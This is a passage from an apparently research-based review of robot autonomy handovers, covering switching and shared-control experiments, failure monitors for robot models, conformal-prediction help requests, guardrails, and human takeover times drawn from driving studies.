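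The number of collisions did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. The averages correspond to ten collisions in the human-initiative runs, six in the mixed-initiative runs and thirteen in the robot-initiative runs. Robot initiative, which people found easiest, had the most collisions, but with so few collisions overall this could easily be due to chance.

The gain in speed is also hard to interpret because everyone did the human-initiative run first and had already driven the maze in three different ways before using the switching program. Chiou and colleagues point out that seven months is a long time to remember a maze. Having learned when to press the button also couldn't have helped anyone in the robot-initiative runs, but participants could still have become better drivers.

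The program started about one in ten of the switches in the mixed-initiative runs, and none for four of the sixteen people. These few switches could still have mattered, because one well-timed switch could save much of the half-minute or more that a robot might otherwise stand idle while its operator sorted cards.

### How much practice is enough

Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, removed the problem by using separate groups. Ten people drove a simulated robot with human-initiative switching and ten with mixed-initiative switching. Everyone first trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to complete an obstacle course within a time limit, without a collision, while coping with both sensor noise and a distracting task. They then drove the same search-and-rescue mission five times. The noise and the distraction came at random moments,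 so people could not learn to anticipate them.

The two groups performed equally well at navigation. With only ten people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from the program, but the result makes it more likely that practice produced much of the 44-second advantage in the earlier experiment. People were also still improving when the trials ended after about 75 minutes.

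Most studies of switching tested beginners. Their results may apply better to an emergency such as the Fukushima nuclear accident, where plant workers had to drive robots after brief training, than to a company whose operators do the job every day. Experienced operators might be so good at teleoperation that they gain little from switching, or they might gain more because they have learned to use the autonomous level properly. Chiou and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which some operators rejected the more autonomous levels and kept to manual ones, possibly because they had too little training to understand the alternatives.

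### The second experiment and the fight for control

For their second experiment, Chiou and colleagues put a real Pioneer-3DX robot on one floor of a university building in Birmingham. Twelve people in another room drove it through a corridor and into three search areas, as if looking for survivors of a disaster. In each area they had to find a hazard sign and a stuffed animal, either a meerkat representing a living victim or a teddy bear representing a dead one. On the way out they marked their finds on a paper floor plan, a task meant to distract them from driving.

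Some of the difficulties were less artificial than those in the maze. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser scanner, and weak Wi-Fi in one office delayed the operator's commands and the video. Each person drove under all three arrangements, in an order that varied between people so that practice would not favour any one arrangement.

| Second experiment (real robot, 12 people) | Time (seconds) | Workload | Collisions per run | Switches per run |
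|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 366.3 | 38.9 | 0.25 | none |
| Human-initiative | 327.9 | 25.9 | 0.08 | 9.1 |
| Mixed-initiative | 349.5 | 29.9 | 0.08 | 15.1, of which 3.4 by the program |

Giving the operator a button saved 38 seconds compared with teleoperation, a significant difference. The mixed-initiative time fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. The program had apparently helped in simulation, but in a real building there was no sign that it improved on the button alone.

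Collisions again did not differ significantly. The averages correspond to five collisions in 36 runs, three under teleoperation and one under each of the other two arrangements. If the true rates matched those in the table, Chiou and colleagues would have needed roughly 75 runs under each arrangement to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether switching makes collisions less likely.

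Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing mixed-initiative result to a "conflict for control". The program was designed on the assumption that whoever is driving follows the planner's route fairly closely. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it or see it in better light, and others took time to get the robot past the box. In both cases the error grew, and the program switched to autonomous driving. Operators who had not finished what they were doing switched back.

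The number of switches fits this account. Mixed-initiative runs had six more switches than human-initiative runs. The program started 3.4 of the extra switches, and operators started about 2.6 more than in human-initiative runs, where only they could switch. Runs in which the program switched more often also took longer. The conflict may have slowed people down, or slow drivers may have produced larger errors and so triggered the program more often. Several participants said they generally trusted the program but sometimes found it intrusive.

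The pause of a couple of seconds after each switch did not prevent the conflict, since a manoeuvre may last much longer. Chiou and colleagues also warn that a switch in the middle of a manoeuvre can cause a collision. Such collisions could cancel the benefit of switching. Chiou and colleagues did not report how many collisions happened this way, and the single collision in the mixed-initiative runs left little to analyse.

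As remedies, they suggest that the program could predict where the operator is trying to go, take account of whether the operator is busy, and explain why it switches. It could also negotiate with the operator, who could refuse to give up control in mid-manoeuvre, while the program could insist in a critical situation. Negotiation would take time, and it would need a way to recognise a critical situation, which a program that only compares speeds does not have.

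### Sharing control instead of passing it

If handovers cause the trouble, a robot that combines the operator's commands with its own might do better than one that switches between them. Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Sharing but Not Caring*. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and guided a simulated telepresence robot (a camera on wheels that lets someone look around a distant place) through a forest with pools of toxic waste. The robot could find its own way to the destination but could not detect the pools, so the operator had to avoid them. Every command took effect a second late.

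In the switching condition, the robot drove itself until the operator pressed a button and steered. In the shared condition, the robot drove itself throughout. The operator used the joystick to mark a line to the left or right of the robot's path, and the planner gave ground along that line a lower penalty, which bent the route in that direction.

Twenty people completed the first experiment. Another twenty completed the second, in which they also had to report animals they saw along the way. Neither experiment found a significant difference between switching and sharing control in completion time, workload, exposure to the waste or the feeling of being in control. Of the 40 participants, 21 preferred switching, often saying that it gave them more control. Some who preferred sharing found that it worked better with the delay.

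Kalliokoski and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare the evidence for a difference with the evidence for none. Most gave moderate or strong support for no difference. This support was weakest for exposure in the second experiment, the outcome closest to harm, which averaged 72.7 with shared control and 79.3 with switching. Shared control could therefore still have a moderate safety benefit when the operator has another task. The experiments had no condition with a fixed level of autonomy, so they cannot show whether either method was better than teleoperation or than leaving the robot alone.

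Sharing control does not remove the conflict between operator and robot either. In an earlier version of the system, the robot returned to its own route as soon as the operator stopped pushing, and participants described "fighting against the robot". The new version was designed to reduce this by making each adjustment last longer. Twelve of the 52 people recruited for the two experiments could not finish both tasks without taking off the headset, which matters for any humanoid whose operator has to take over through one.

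A newer method changes the balance between person and software gradually. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, track the operator's eyes and joystick movements to estimate which of six objects the operator wants. The software then gives itself more authority as it becomes more certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

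Ĥ = −(Σ bᵢ ln bᵢ) / ln 6

where bᵢ is the estimated probability that the operator wants object i. The operator's command has weight Ĥ, and the pull toward the likely objects has weight 1 − Ĥ. When all six objects are equally likely, Ĥ is 1 and the operator has full control. If one object has a probability of 90% and the others 2% each, Ĥ is about 0.27, and the software has nearly three quarters of the weight.

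Twenty people used the method to pick items out of a container with a robot arm on a fixed base. They took 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two existing methods that rely on the arm's distance from the objects. The arm also travelled a shorter distance, and people used the joystick less. However, they did not rate the new method significantly better than the faster existing method for control, predictability or workload.

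These results concern efficiency. Genua and colleagues reported no safety outcome and did not compare their method with letting the operator switch. They argue, plausibly, that abrupt switching can disorient people, but a gradual transition has its own risk. Suppose the software assigns each of two objects a 50% probability of being the operator's target. Ĥ is then about 0.39, so the software has 61% of the weight even though the two objects are equally likely, and it pulls the robot's hand toward a point halfway between them. The operator may soon break the tie by glancing at the right object. But if the objects were two cups on a hospital table with a patient's hand between them, the robot would already be moving toward the patient's hand.

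### A switching rule based on distance

All these systems change the balance of control in response to progress, intention or the operator's own judgement. Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation*, used a rule based on safety alone. Sixteen people without motor impairments drove a robotic wheelchair round obstacle courses while doing a distracting task on a tablet. At the lowest of its three levels of autonomy, the wheelchair followed the joystick. At the middle level it blocked commands that would lead to a collision, and at the highest it gave equal weight to the driver's commands and those of its obstacle-avoidance software.

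The rule raised the level by one step after the nearest obstacle had been within 0.65 metres for more than three seconds, and lowered it after the nearest obstacle had been more than 0.75 metres away for as long. It did nothing between the two distances, which helps prevent the rapid switching that a single threshold can cause. Drivers could also ask for more or less help, and their requests always overrode the rule. This settles conflicts over control in advance, but it also lets a mistaken driver reduce the protection.

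Because of the three-second wait, the rule responds to lingering near obstacles but misses sudden danger. A wheelchair heading straight for a wall faster than about 0.22 metres per second covers the last 0.65 metres in less than three seconds. It would reach the wall before the rule raised the level, so the collision protection would help only if it were already on.

Miller and colleagues recorded 1,044 changes of level, some initiated by drivers and some by the rule, and trained programs to predict them. They did not test whether the changes prevented collisions. Using only the driver's joystick commands, the best conventional program reached an accuracy of 59.2%, compared with 45.9% for guessing. Measures of how far the driver's commands differed from those of the obstacle-avoidance software raised the accuracy to 85.4%, and adding all the other signals, including distance to obstacles,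 raised it to 91.9%. Part of that last gain is circular, because the rule itself used distance to determine when to change the level.

Disagreement between the operator and the software is thus a good sign that a switch is coming. It also caused the trouble in the Birmingham corridor, where the operators had good reasons for leaving the planner's route. A program that switches whenever the two disagree would need a way to determine which is right.

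### From wheels to legs

When operators in the maze neglected the robot, it stood still and the only consequence was delay, so these trials could not measure the harm a walking robot might do while nobody was properly in control of it. Chiou and colleagues also switched control of only one function, driving, so their results do not show how often taking over a humanoid's arms would upset its balance.

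The trials also left out the people a humanoid might hurt. Chiou and colleagues ran their second experiment at weekends and outside working hours to keep the building empty. This gave them better control over the experiment, but it meant the robot could hit only walls and furniture. Their overall score added ten seconds to a run for each collision, so an arrangement that saved eleven seconds and caused one more collision would count as an improvement. That penalty may be reasonable for a small robot bumping into a wall, but it is too small for a humanoid that could knock someone over.

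Most of the operators were male students in their early twenties who had experience with video games. They drove for six or seven minutes at a time and knew that something would soon go wrong. Someone who had been watching a reliable humanoid through a night shift would be in a very different state when it needed help.

Serious harm is also too rare to show up in trials of this length. The runs in the two experiments lasted less than nine hours in total. The earlier hospital example used rates of 0.00575 harms an hour under teleoperation and 0.00275 with switching. At those rates, researchers would need about 7,400 hours of operation under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

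Neither experiment tested what happens when the operator cannot control the robot, which is when software most needs the authority to switch. Chiou and colleagues argue that a mixed-initiative program provides a backup if the connection fails or the operator is suddenly taken ill, but they say they did not evaluate this.

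## Tests of whether a robot can tell when it needs help

The switching program that Chiou and colleagues built could detect only that a robot was moving more slowly than planned. To hand over control when it is about to drop something or hurt someone, a robot needs a runtime monitor, which is software that checks the robot's operation as it works and raises an alarm when something is going wrong. Because the operator may be busy with another robot, the handover depends on the monitor raising the alarm early enough to be useful.

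### What a monitor can measure

Many monitors look for signs of uncertainty in the robot's choice of action. Most robots in recent tests run on a vision-language-action model, which is trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements. The model typically plans a short burst of movement, the robot carries out part of it, and the model plans again, so successive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts don't match, something may be wrong.

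*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines this check with a test for unfamiliar input. The test compares the numbers passing through the model's network with those that the training data produced, and treats an unusual pattern as a warning. The method doesn't need recordings of failures. But an unfamiliar scene is not necessarily dangerous, and the test might raise an alarm over a new tablecloth but not over a toddler in a familiar kitchen.

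Engineers who have recordings of failures can train a small detector to recognise the signals inside the robot's model that come before one. They can also have a separate model judge the scene. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a general vision-language model to judge from camera images whether the robot is in a failure state at the last frame. A single "yes" at any moment counts as a failure of the whole attempt, which raises the false alarm rate. If the vision-language model is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent, 50 checks will produce a false alarm in about 40% of successful attempts.

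Outside models also need a lot of computing power. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, 2026) found that simple probes of a robot model's own signals detected failures about as well as outside models or better, in simulation and on real tasks. Some systems combine methods. Sentinel, one of several monitors that *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes, checks whether successive plans agree and has a vision-language model assess progress. *ReAP* (2026) estimates the risk of a proposed action before the robot takes it, which could in principle give an operator more time.

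### Asking when more than one option remains

A well-known method for deciding when a robot should ask for help comes from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model plans the robot's next action, and a statistical technique called conformal prediction determines whether the robot goes ahead or asks a person. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect N example situations, the calibration set. For each one, the language model lists possible next actions and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1, and the researchers mark the right action.
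2. For each example, they calculate a score, 1 minus the confidence in the right action. The score is high when the model gave the right action little weight.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it presents them to a person and asks which is right.

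Suppose a hospital calibrates its delivery robot on nine situations and accepts an error rate of 20%. The model's confidence in the right action is 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 is 8, q is the eighth-lowest score (1 minus the confidence), which is 0.70. The robot therefore keeps actions with a confidence of at least 0.30.

Someone now tells the robot to give the tray to the nurse, but there are two nurses in the room. The model gives a confidence of 0.48 to the nurse at the desk, 0.35 to the nurse by the bed, and less than 0.30 to each other action. Two actions remain, so the robot asks. If the confidences had been 0.85 and 0.10, it would have taken the tray to the desk without asking.

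### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that the remaining actions include the right one in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new situations, or 80% in the example. If the person then always picks correctly, the robot chooses the right action at least that often.

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidences are badly wrong, because the robot asks more questions when the model is poor. Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the options labelled D and E. The system still met its 85% target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with a better model.

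The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. With nine examples, one set in a hundred would be so unrepresentative that the true figure would be below about 46%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which raises the corresponding figure to about 75%. They also tighten the threshold so that the target holds with 99% confidence for their particular set.

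Several things can make the guarantee lapse:

- The new situations are of a different kind from those in the calibration set, for example because the hospital moves the robot from a ward to the basement.
- The description of the scene that the language model receives is wrong or incomplete. A robot that has not detected a spill has no reason to be uncertain about it.
- The person gives a wrong answer, or none.
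- The robot chooses the right action but fails to carry it out.

The last of these noticeably affected the results when Ren and colleagues tested a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot had the right plan in 87% of trials, above the 85% target, but completed the task in only 76%.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the rate of errors, not the harm they cause. Misplacing a doughnut counts the same as putting a metal bowl in a microwave. The errors can also be concentrated in one type of situation, so a robot could meet its target across a whole hospital while doing badly in every crowd.

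In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food, it had the right plan in 76% of trials when it could ask for help and 41% when it could not. But it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. That may be acceptable for an arm at a table with someone standing by, but an operator with five robots could not keep up.

### Detectors that read internal signals

Ren and colleagues' method checks the choice of action, so it cannot detect a grip that is slipping. Detectors that read a vision-language-action model's internal signals can, in principle. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained one called VLA-TuG on two widely used models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. They marked the moment each failed attempt went wrong, which was the first obvious mistake or, if there was none, the point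 where a human operator would have taken over. They trained the detector only on what happened before that moment, so that it would learn the signs of a coming failure instead of what a failure looks like.

The main measure is the percentage of failures the detector catches in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that picked attempts at random and raised its alarm at the start would score 20. On a real Kinova robot arm, VLA-TuG scored 47.6 for tasks it had trained on but only 25.8 for a new task, not much better than chance. In simulation, its score fell from 67.8 to 39.0 when the robot had to use a new skill. VLA-TuG was still the best of nine methods in four of the six tests on new tasks.

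Podolinsky and colleagues also tried to guarantee the detector's performance. Many detectors set their alarm threshold using only successful attempts. *FailureSpot* (2026), for instance, uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes during a task, because scores vary even when nothing is wrong. Using only successful attempts limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. VLA-TuG's method looks for a threshold that meets both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate, and it returns no threshold if the calibration data cannot support both.

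The method returned no threshold in four to seven of 14 simulated runs, depending on the targets. In the remaining runs, it met both targets on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of those runs and the early-detection target in 57 to 90%. On the real arm, each run had only 12 to 14 successful attempts for calibration, too few for a useful guarantee.

An alarm is more useful to an operator if it comes with a reason. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's internal signals into features that correspond to recognisable facts or decisions, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "about to close the gripper". If the second feature is active but the first is not, the monitor can report that the robot decided to close its gripper too early.

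Ahmed and colleagues tested the monitor on a real robot arm that had to place a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. Its best version caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts. The alarm came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. Operators usually stopped it about two seconds after the attempt went wrong, so the alarm came at roughly the moment of failure, not before it. When the robot stacked cups, the same version caught every failure on the second cup and none on the first. The monitor's explanation was right for only three of the eight stove failures that they could check. A wrong explanation could mislead an operator who has just taken over.

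### False alarms and late alarms

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, asked whether acting on an alarm improves the outcome. They saved the state of simulated robots at many points during 1,562 attempts, then tried different responses from those points. The robot either carried on, or paused, backed away and tried again, sometimes after releasing what it held.

One model, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 times on a set of harder tasks. Only 14 of these failures had a point at which the robot still had at least an even chance of success if it carried on. The number rose to 33 if the robot backed away before continuing. In those cases, the last good opportunity typically came at about step 64 of 220, but a monitor that counted the steps since the robot last made progress raised its alarms at step 133 on average. A skilled operator might have rescued some attempts that the scripted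 response could not, but Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did not test human takeovers.

| Test | Failures caught | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Timing of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues, real arm, pot and lid | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 | 2 seconds before the operator stopped the arm (median) |
| The same method, simulated π0.5 | 99% | 3% | 10 steps after the failure began (median) |
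| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, steps since progress, simulated OpenVLA-OFT | 88% | 7.3% | Step 133 of 220 (mean) |
| The same monitor, simulated π0.5 | 52% | 7.0% | Step 129 of 220 (mean) |

High detection rates in simulation can be misleading. Every failed attempt in *RESCUE* ran out of time, so a step counter alone could perfectly separate failed attempts from successful ones.

*RESCUE* also calculates the highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor is still worth using, if each alarm makes the robot stop and start again. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would not be worth using if it interrupted more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful attempts. For the step-counting monitor with OpenVLA-OFT, the limit was 1.0%, but the actual rate was 7.3%. Another detector, set to produce false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, produced them in 26.5% on new tasks.

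These limits are so strict because the calculation counts only time and restarts. If each failure also caused harm that stopping the robot would prevent, then by the same formula the step-counting monitor would break even when that harm was about 0.6 times as bad as a restart. An injury is far worse than that, so a monitor that doesn't save a warehouse enough time to justify using it could still be a good safety device, provided its alarms come in time.

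False alarms become a bigger share of all alarms as robots improve. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful attempts. If half of all attempts fail, 94% of its alarms are real. If one attempt in a hundred fails, only 14% are real, and the operator deals with about six false alarms for each real one. Most research tests resemble the first case, but a humanoid working in a hospital would have to fail less often than that. More than half of the attempts failed on Podolinsky and colleagues' real arm and in their largest simulated set.

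### Monitors on humanoids

Most of these tests used a single arm, but Periasami, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FRAMES*, built a monitor for a Unitree G1 humanoid that has to walk up to objects, grasp them and carry them. A vision-language model judges each skill from several camera views and object-contact data. When it detects a failure, the system stops the skill and hands over to a second program, which plans a recovery from a description of the problem. An earlier G1 system with vision-language monitoring, described in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation* (2025), succeeded in 73% of real-world trials. That figure is for the whole system and does not show how many failures the monitor caught.

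Predicting falls is a narrower task, and fall predictors for humanoids have had better results. The predictor in *SafeFall* (2025) gives 410 milliseconds of warning before the robot hits the ground and mistakes fewer than 0.1% of stable states for falls. *Standing Tall* (2025) reports no false alarms for two-legged robots that were standing still when something went wrong.

A false-alarm rate per state is hard to compare with a rate per attempt. A predictor that checked the robot 50 times a second and was wrong 0.05% of the time would raise a false alarm every 40 seconds on average if its errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so separate false alarms would be rarer, but even a few an hour would be a problem if each one made the robot brace for a fall.

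Human reaction time alone uses up most of the 410 milliseconds, which leaves too little time for a handover. A fall alarm therefore has to go to software, which can at least soften the landing. *Knowing Their Limits*, from the CMU Robotics Institute, describes another monitor that alerts the operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely.

### Slowing down as warning signs accumulate

A monitor can also make the robot gradually more cautious instead of waiting to raise an alarm. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) proposes that a humanoid estimate the risk of an accident from small warning signs, or precursors, and move less aggressively as they accumulate. Wen collected 126 events from research papers, industrial reports and online videos. In 73% of the accidents, at least two precursors overlapped within about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

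The formula for the estimated probability of an accident is

P = (1 − e^(−cr)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

where m is the number of different kinds of precursor, r is how often they have occurred recently, and a, b and c are constants that Wen sets to 1.6, 2 and 1.2. Wen calls 1 − P the robot's "trust" in its own stability. When this falls below 0.3, the robot cancels its next step, spreads its arms for balance and stiffens its stance.

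Wen's example is a humanoid falling onto a person. When one foot first slips slightly, P is 0.12. At 0.48 seconds the torso jerks and P rises to 0.46. At 1.12 seconds the robot's weight shifts sideways, P reaches 0.81, and the emergency measures begin. That is late for a walking robot, because in the pendulum model an uncorrected balance error grows about 40-fold in that time. In practice, the robot's balance software would be working to correct the error.

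A weakness of the formula is that, with these constants, one kind of precursor can never raise P above 0.17, however often it occurs, and two kinds can never raise it above 0.5. A robot whose foot slipped ten times in a row would not reach the emergency threshold.

The only test was one simulated case, in which the robot recovered its balance, and Wen states that "no experimental validation is claimed". The data couldn't have supported much more, because every event in the collection ended in a hazard. They don't show how often the same precursors occur without a hazard following, so nobody can say how often a robot using the formula would slow down unnecessarily.

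### Ask a person or build in a guardrail?

Researchers disagree about how much a robot should rely on people when its monitor detects a problem. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to relying on them heavily. First, uncertainty alone probably won't reveal every dangerous situation. One hazard the paper describes is a robot handing uncut blueberries to a one-year-old, who could choke on them. If a parent has asked for blueberries, the robot may be certain about what to do and so not ask for help. Second, a robot that defers too readily can overwhelm its operators and cause delays. Anushri Dixit and Anirudha Majumdar co-wrote both this paper and *Robots That Ask For Help*, in which the arm needed help in 92% of trials.

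The alternative is a guardrail, software that blocks or changes a dangerous action without waiting for anyone. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for putting guardrails in separate layers outside the robot's main model. A monitoring layer assesses risk. A "decision gate" then rejects unsuitable plans, and an "action gate" corrects individual movements before they reach the motors.

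One example, a thought experiment rather than a trial, involves a household robot that is carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze while still holding the pan. In the proposed design, the monitoring layer instead raises the minimum distance between the robot and the child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre. The action gate then slows the robot and steers it to a place farther away where it can put the pan down. This would be quicker than calling an operator, and probably safer if the robot tracks the child accurately.

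Sinha and colleagues point out that a guardrail for a robot that can do anything needs an equally broad understanding of safety. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a guardrail with its own large model may be slow, and that this model may have learned from the same data as the robot's and make the same mistakes. They therefore want monitors to be as independent as possible of the model they check, and to avoid its internal signals unless the model is designed to expose them. But some of the best results in the detection research come from reading those signals. Using both kinds of monitor would reduce the risk of a shared blind spot but would probably add false alarms.

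The two approaches suit different problems. A guardrail can keep a robot one metre from a child, because software can measure distance and react within a fraction of a second. A guardrail cannot work out which nurse someone meant, so the robot has to ask, and it can safely wait for the answer if it is standing securely. In Kim and colleagues' design, a person still makes some decisions, including when the action gate cannot find a safe way to continue. In the kitchen, the robot would then call an operator only after it had run out of safe options, while it was holding a hot pan and a child was approaching.

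## Experiments on people taking over from automation

A robot that calls an operator when it runs out of safe options relies on that person to help in time. Researchers have studied such takeovers for decades, first in industrial plants and aircraft and more recently in cars. Most of their findings suggest that a person watching a screen cannot be relied on to step in at any moment.

### Why a watcher may be a poor rescuer

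In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator spends most of the day watching, and takes over only when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. But physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may no longer have the skill of an expert.

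People also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to respond at once must act on very little information.

After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but the operator is then unlikely to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

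Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a humanoid's ankle joint were working loose, for example, its balance software might correct for the wobble so well that the robot looked steady on the operator's screen until the wobble became too large to correct.

The more reliable automation is, the less prepared its overseers tend to be to take over, a problem Mica Endsley calls the "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). They lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is around the machine, what it means and what will probably happen next. In the earlier hospital example, handovers were worth making only if they became safer as robots improved, but the conundrum suggests that they will tend to become more dangerous.

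A person taking over from automation needs spare mental capacity as well as situation awareness. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better awareness looked up and switched modes sooner after an alert, but awareness added little to predictions of how soon they made their first deliberate driving input. Drivers with less spare mental capacity were consistently slower to make that input, which is a concern if an operator is already dealing with another robot.

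An operator may also be wrong about which level of autonomy is active, which is called mode confusion. Suppose the operator of the hospital robot believes that its hand is holding the tray by itself, when it is actually copying the operator's own hand. The operator relaxes their fingers and the tray falls. Mode confusion can thus leave nobody in control, unlike the conflict in the Birmingham corridor, where operator and program fought for control. A humanoid can have different levels for walking, arms and balance, so there are more combinations to confuse than in a car.

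Handing control back to the automation can also be confusing. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped them when needed. Participants complained that they could not tell when a truck could take over again.

### How long a takeover takes

The largest body of evidence comes from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the interval between an alert or a visible hazard and the driver's first response, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

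To find out what makes people slower, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic around | +0.49 seconds |
| Able to anticipate the alert | −0.54 seconds |
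| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 seconds |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. People given more time took over more slowly, partly because they used the time to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one. A fast takeover may just be a frightened driver braking or swerving hard.

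Average takeover times also obscure the cases that matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues point out that collisions depend on unusually slow responses, and that the averages leave out drivers who never responded. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If those times follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail typical of such data, about one takeover in a hundred would take more than ten seconds.

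Nearly all of the 129 studies used simulators, and people can be faster on the road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers recorded. The drivers were probably trained testers who were expecting trouble, so a bored supervisor would likely be slower.

The danger of a collision can keep rising after a person takes control. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers on real roads taking over from driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. For these cases, Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide at their current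 speeds. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

This doesn't show that the handovers made things worse, because the gap was already closing, brakes take time to work, and nobody knows what the software would have done if it had stayed in control. But a robot's designers would have to allow for the same lag, because a person's first input comes well before the situation improves.

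Wang and Zhou also found that in 65.6% of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. These drivers had noticed a problem by themselves. This is evidence that supervisors who are watching the road can intervene effectively, although these drivers were sitting in the car with the pedals within reach.

### Operators who are somewhere else

A remote operator sees the scene through cameras, feels little or nothing of the machine's motion and has to allow for network delay. Over a good connection, this delay can be much shorter than the seconds a takeover requires. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026), 20 people in Bristol controlled a robot arm in Genoa with a round-trip delay below 100 milliseconds. Delays on mobile networks are less predictable.

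*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied 25 trainees who drove cars around Las Vegas from a control centre, with a safety driver in each car. In 14,292 kilometres of driving, the safety drivers intervened 183 times, on average once every 78 kilometres, because the remote driver had made a mistake or failed to react. The trainees drove in daylight, without rain or snow, on roads with speed limits of up to 35 miles per hour. Hans works for Vay, the company that built the system.

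The trainees were in continuous control and knew what had been happening on the road. An operator who has just taken over a machine in difficulty would probably do worse.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested how well people helped a robot. They asked 27 people to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. In each tunnel, participants could intervene once by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to compare how much of the tunnel the robot explored with and without that help.

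The 11 novices' help did not significantly improve on the robot working alone. They intervened earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who did better. In one tunnel, however, the robot explored more by itself than with human help, because its only serious mistake came late and few people noticed it.

Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, the experienced group at 6.8, and the intermediate group at 4.2. An operator's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they should have control. The published significance levels overstate the evidence on expertise, because the analysis treats each person's four runs as if they came from four different people.

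### One operator, several robots

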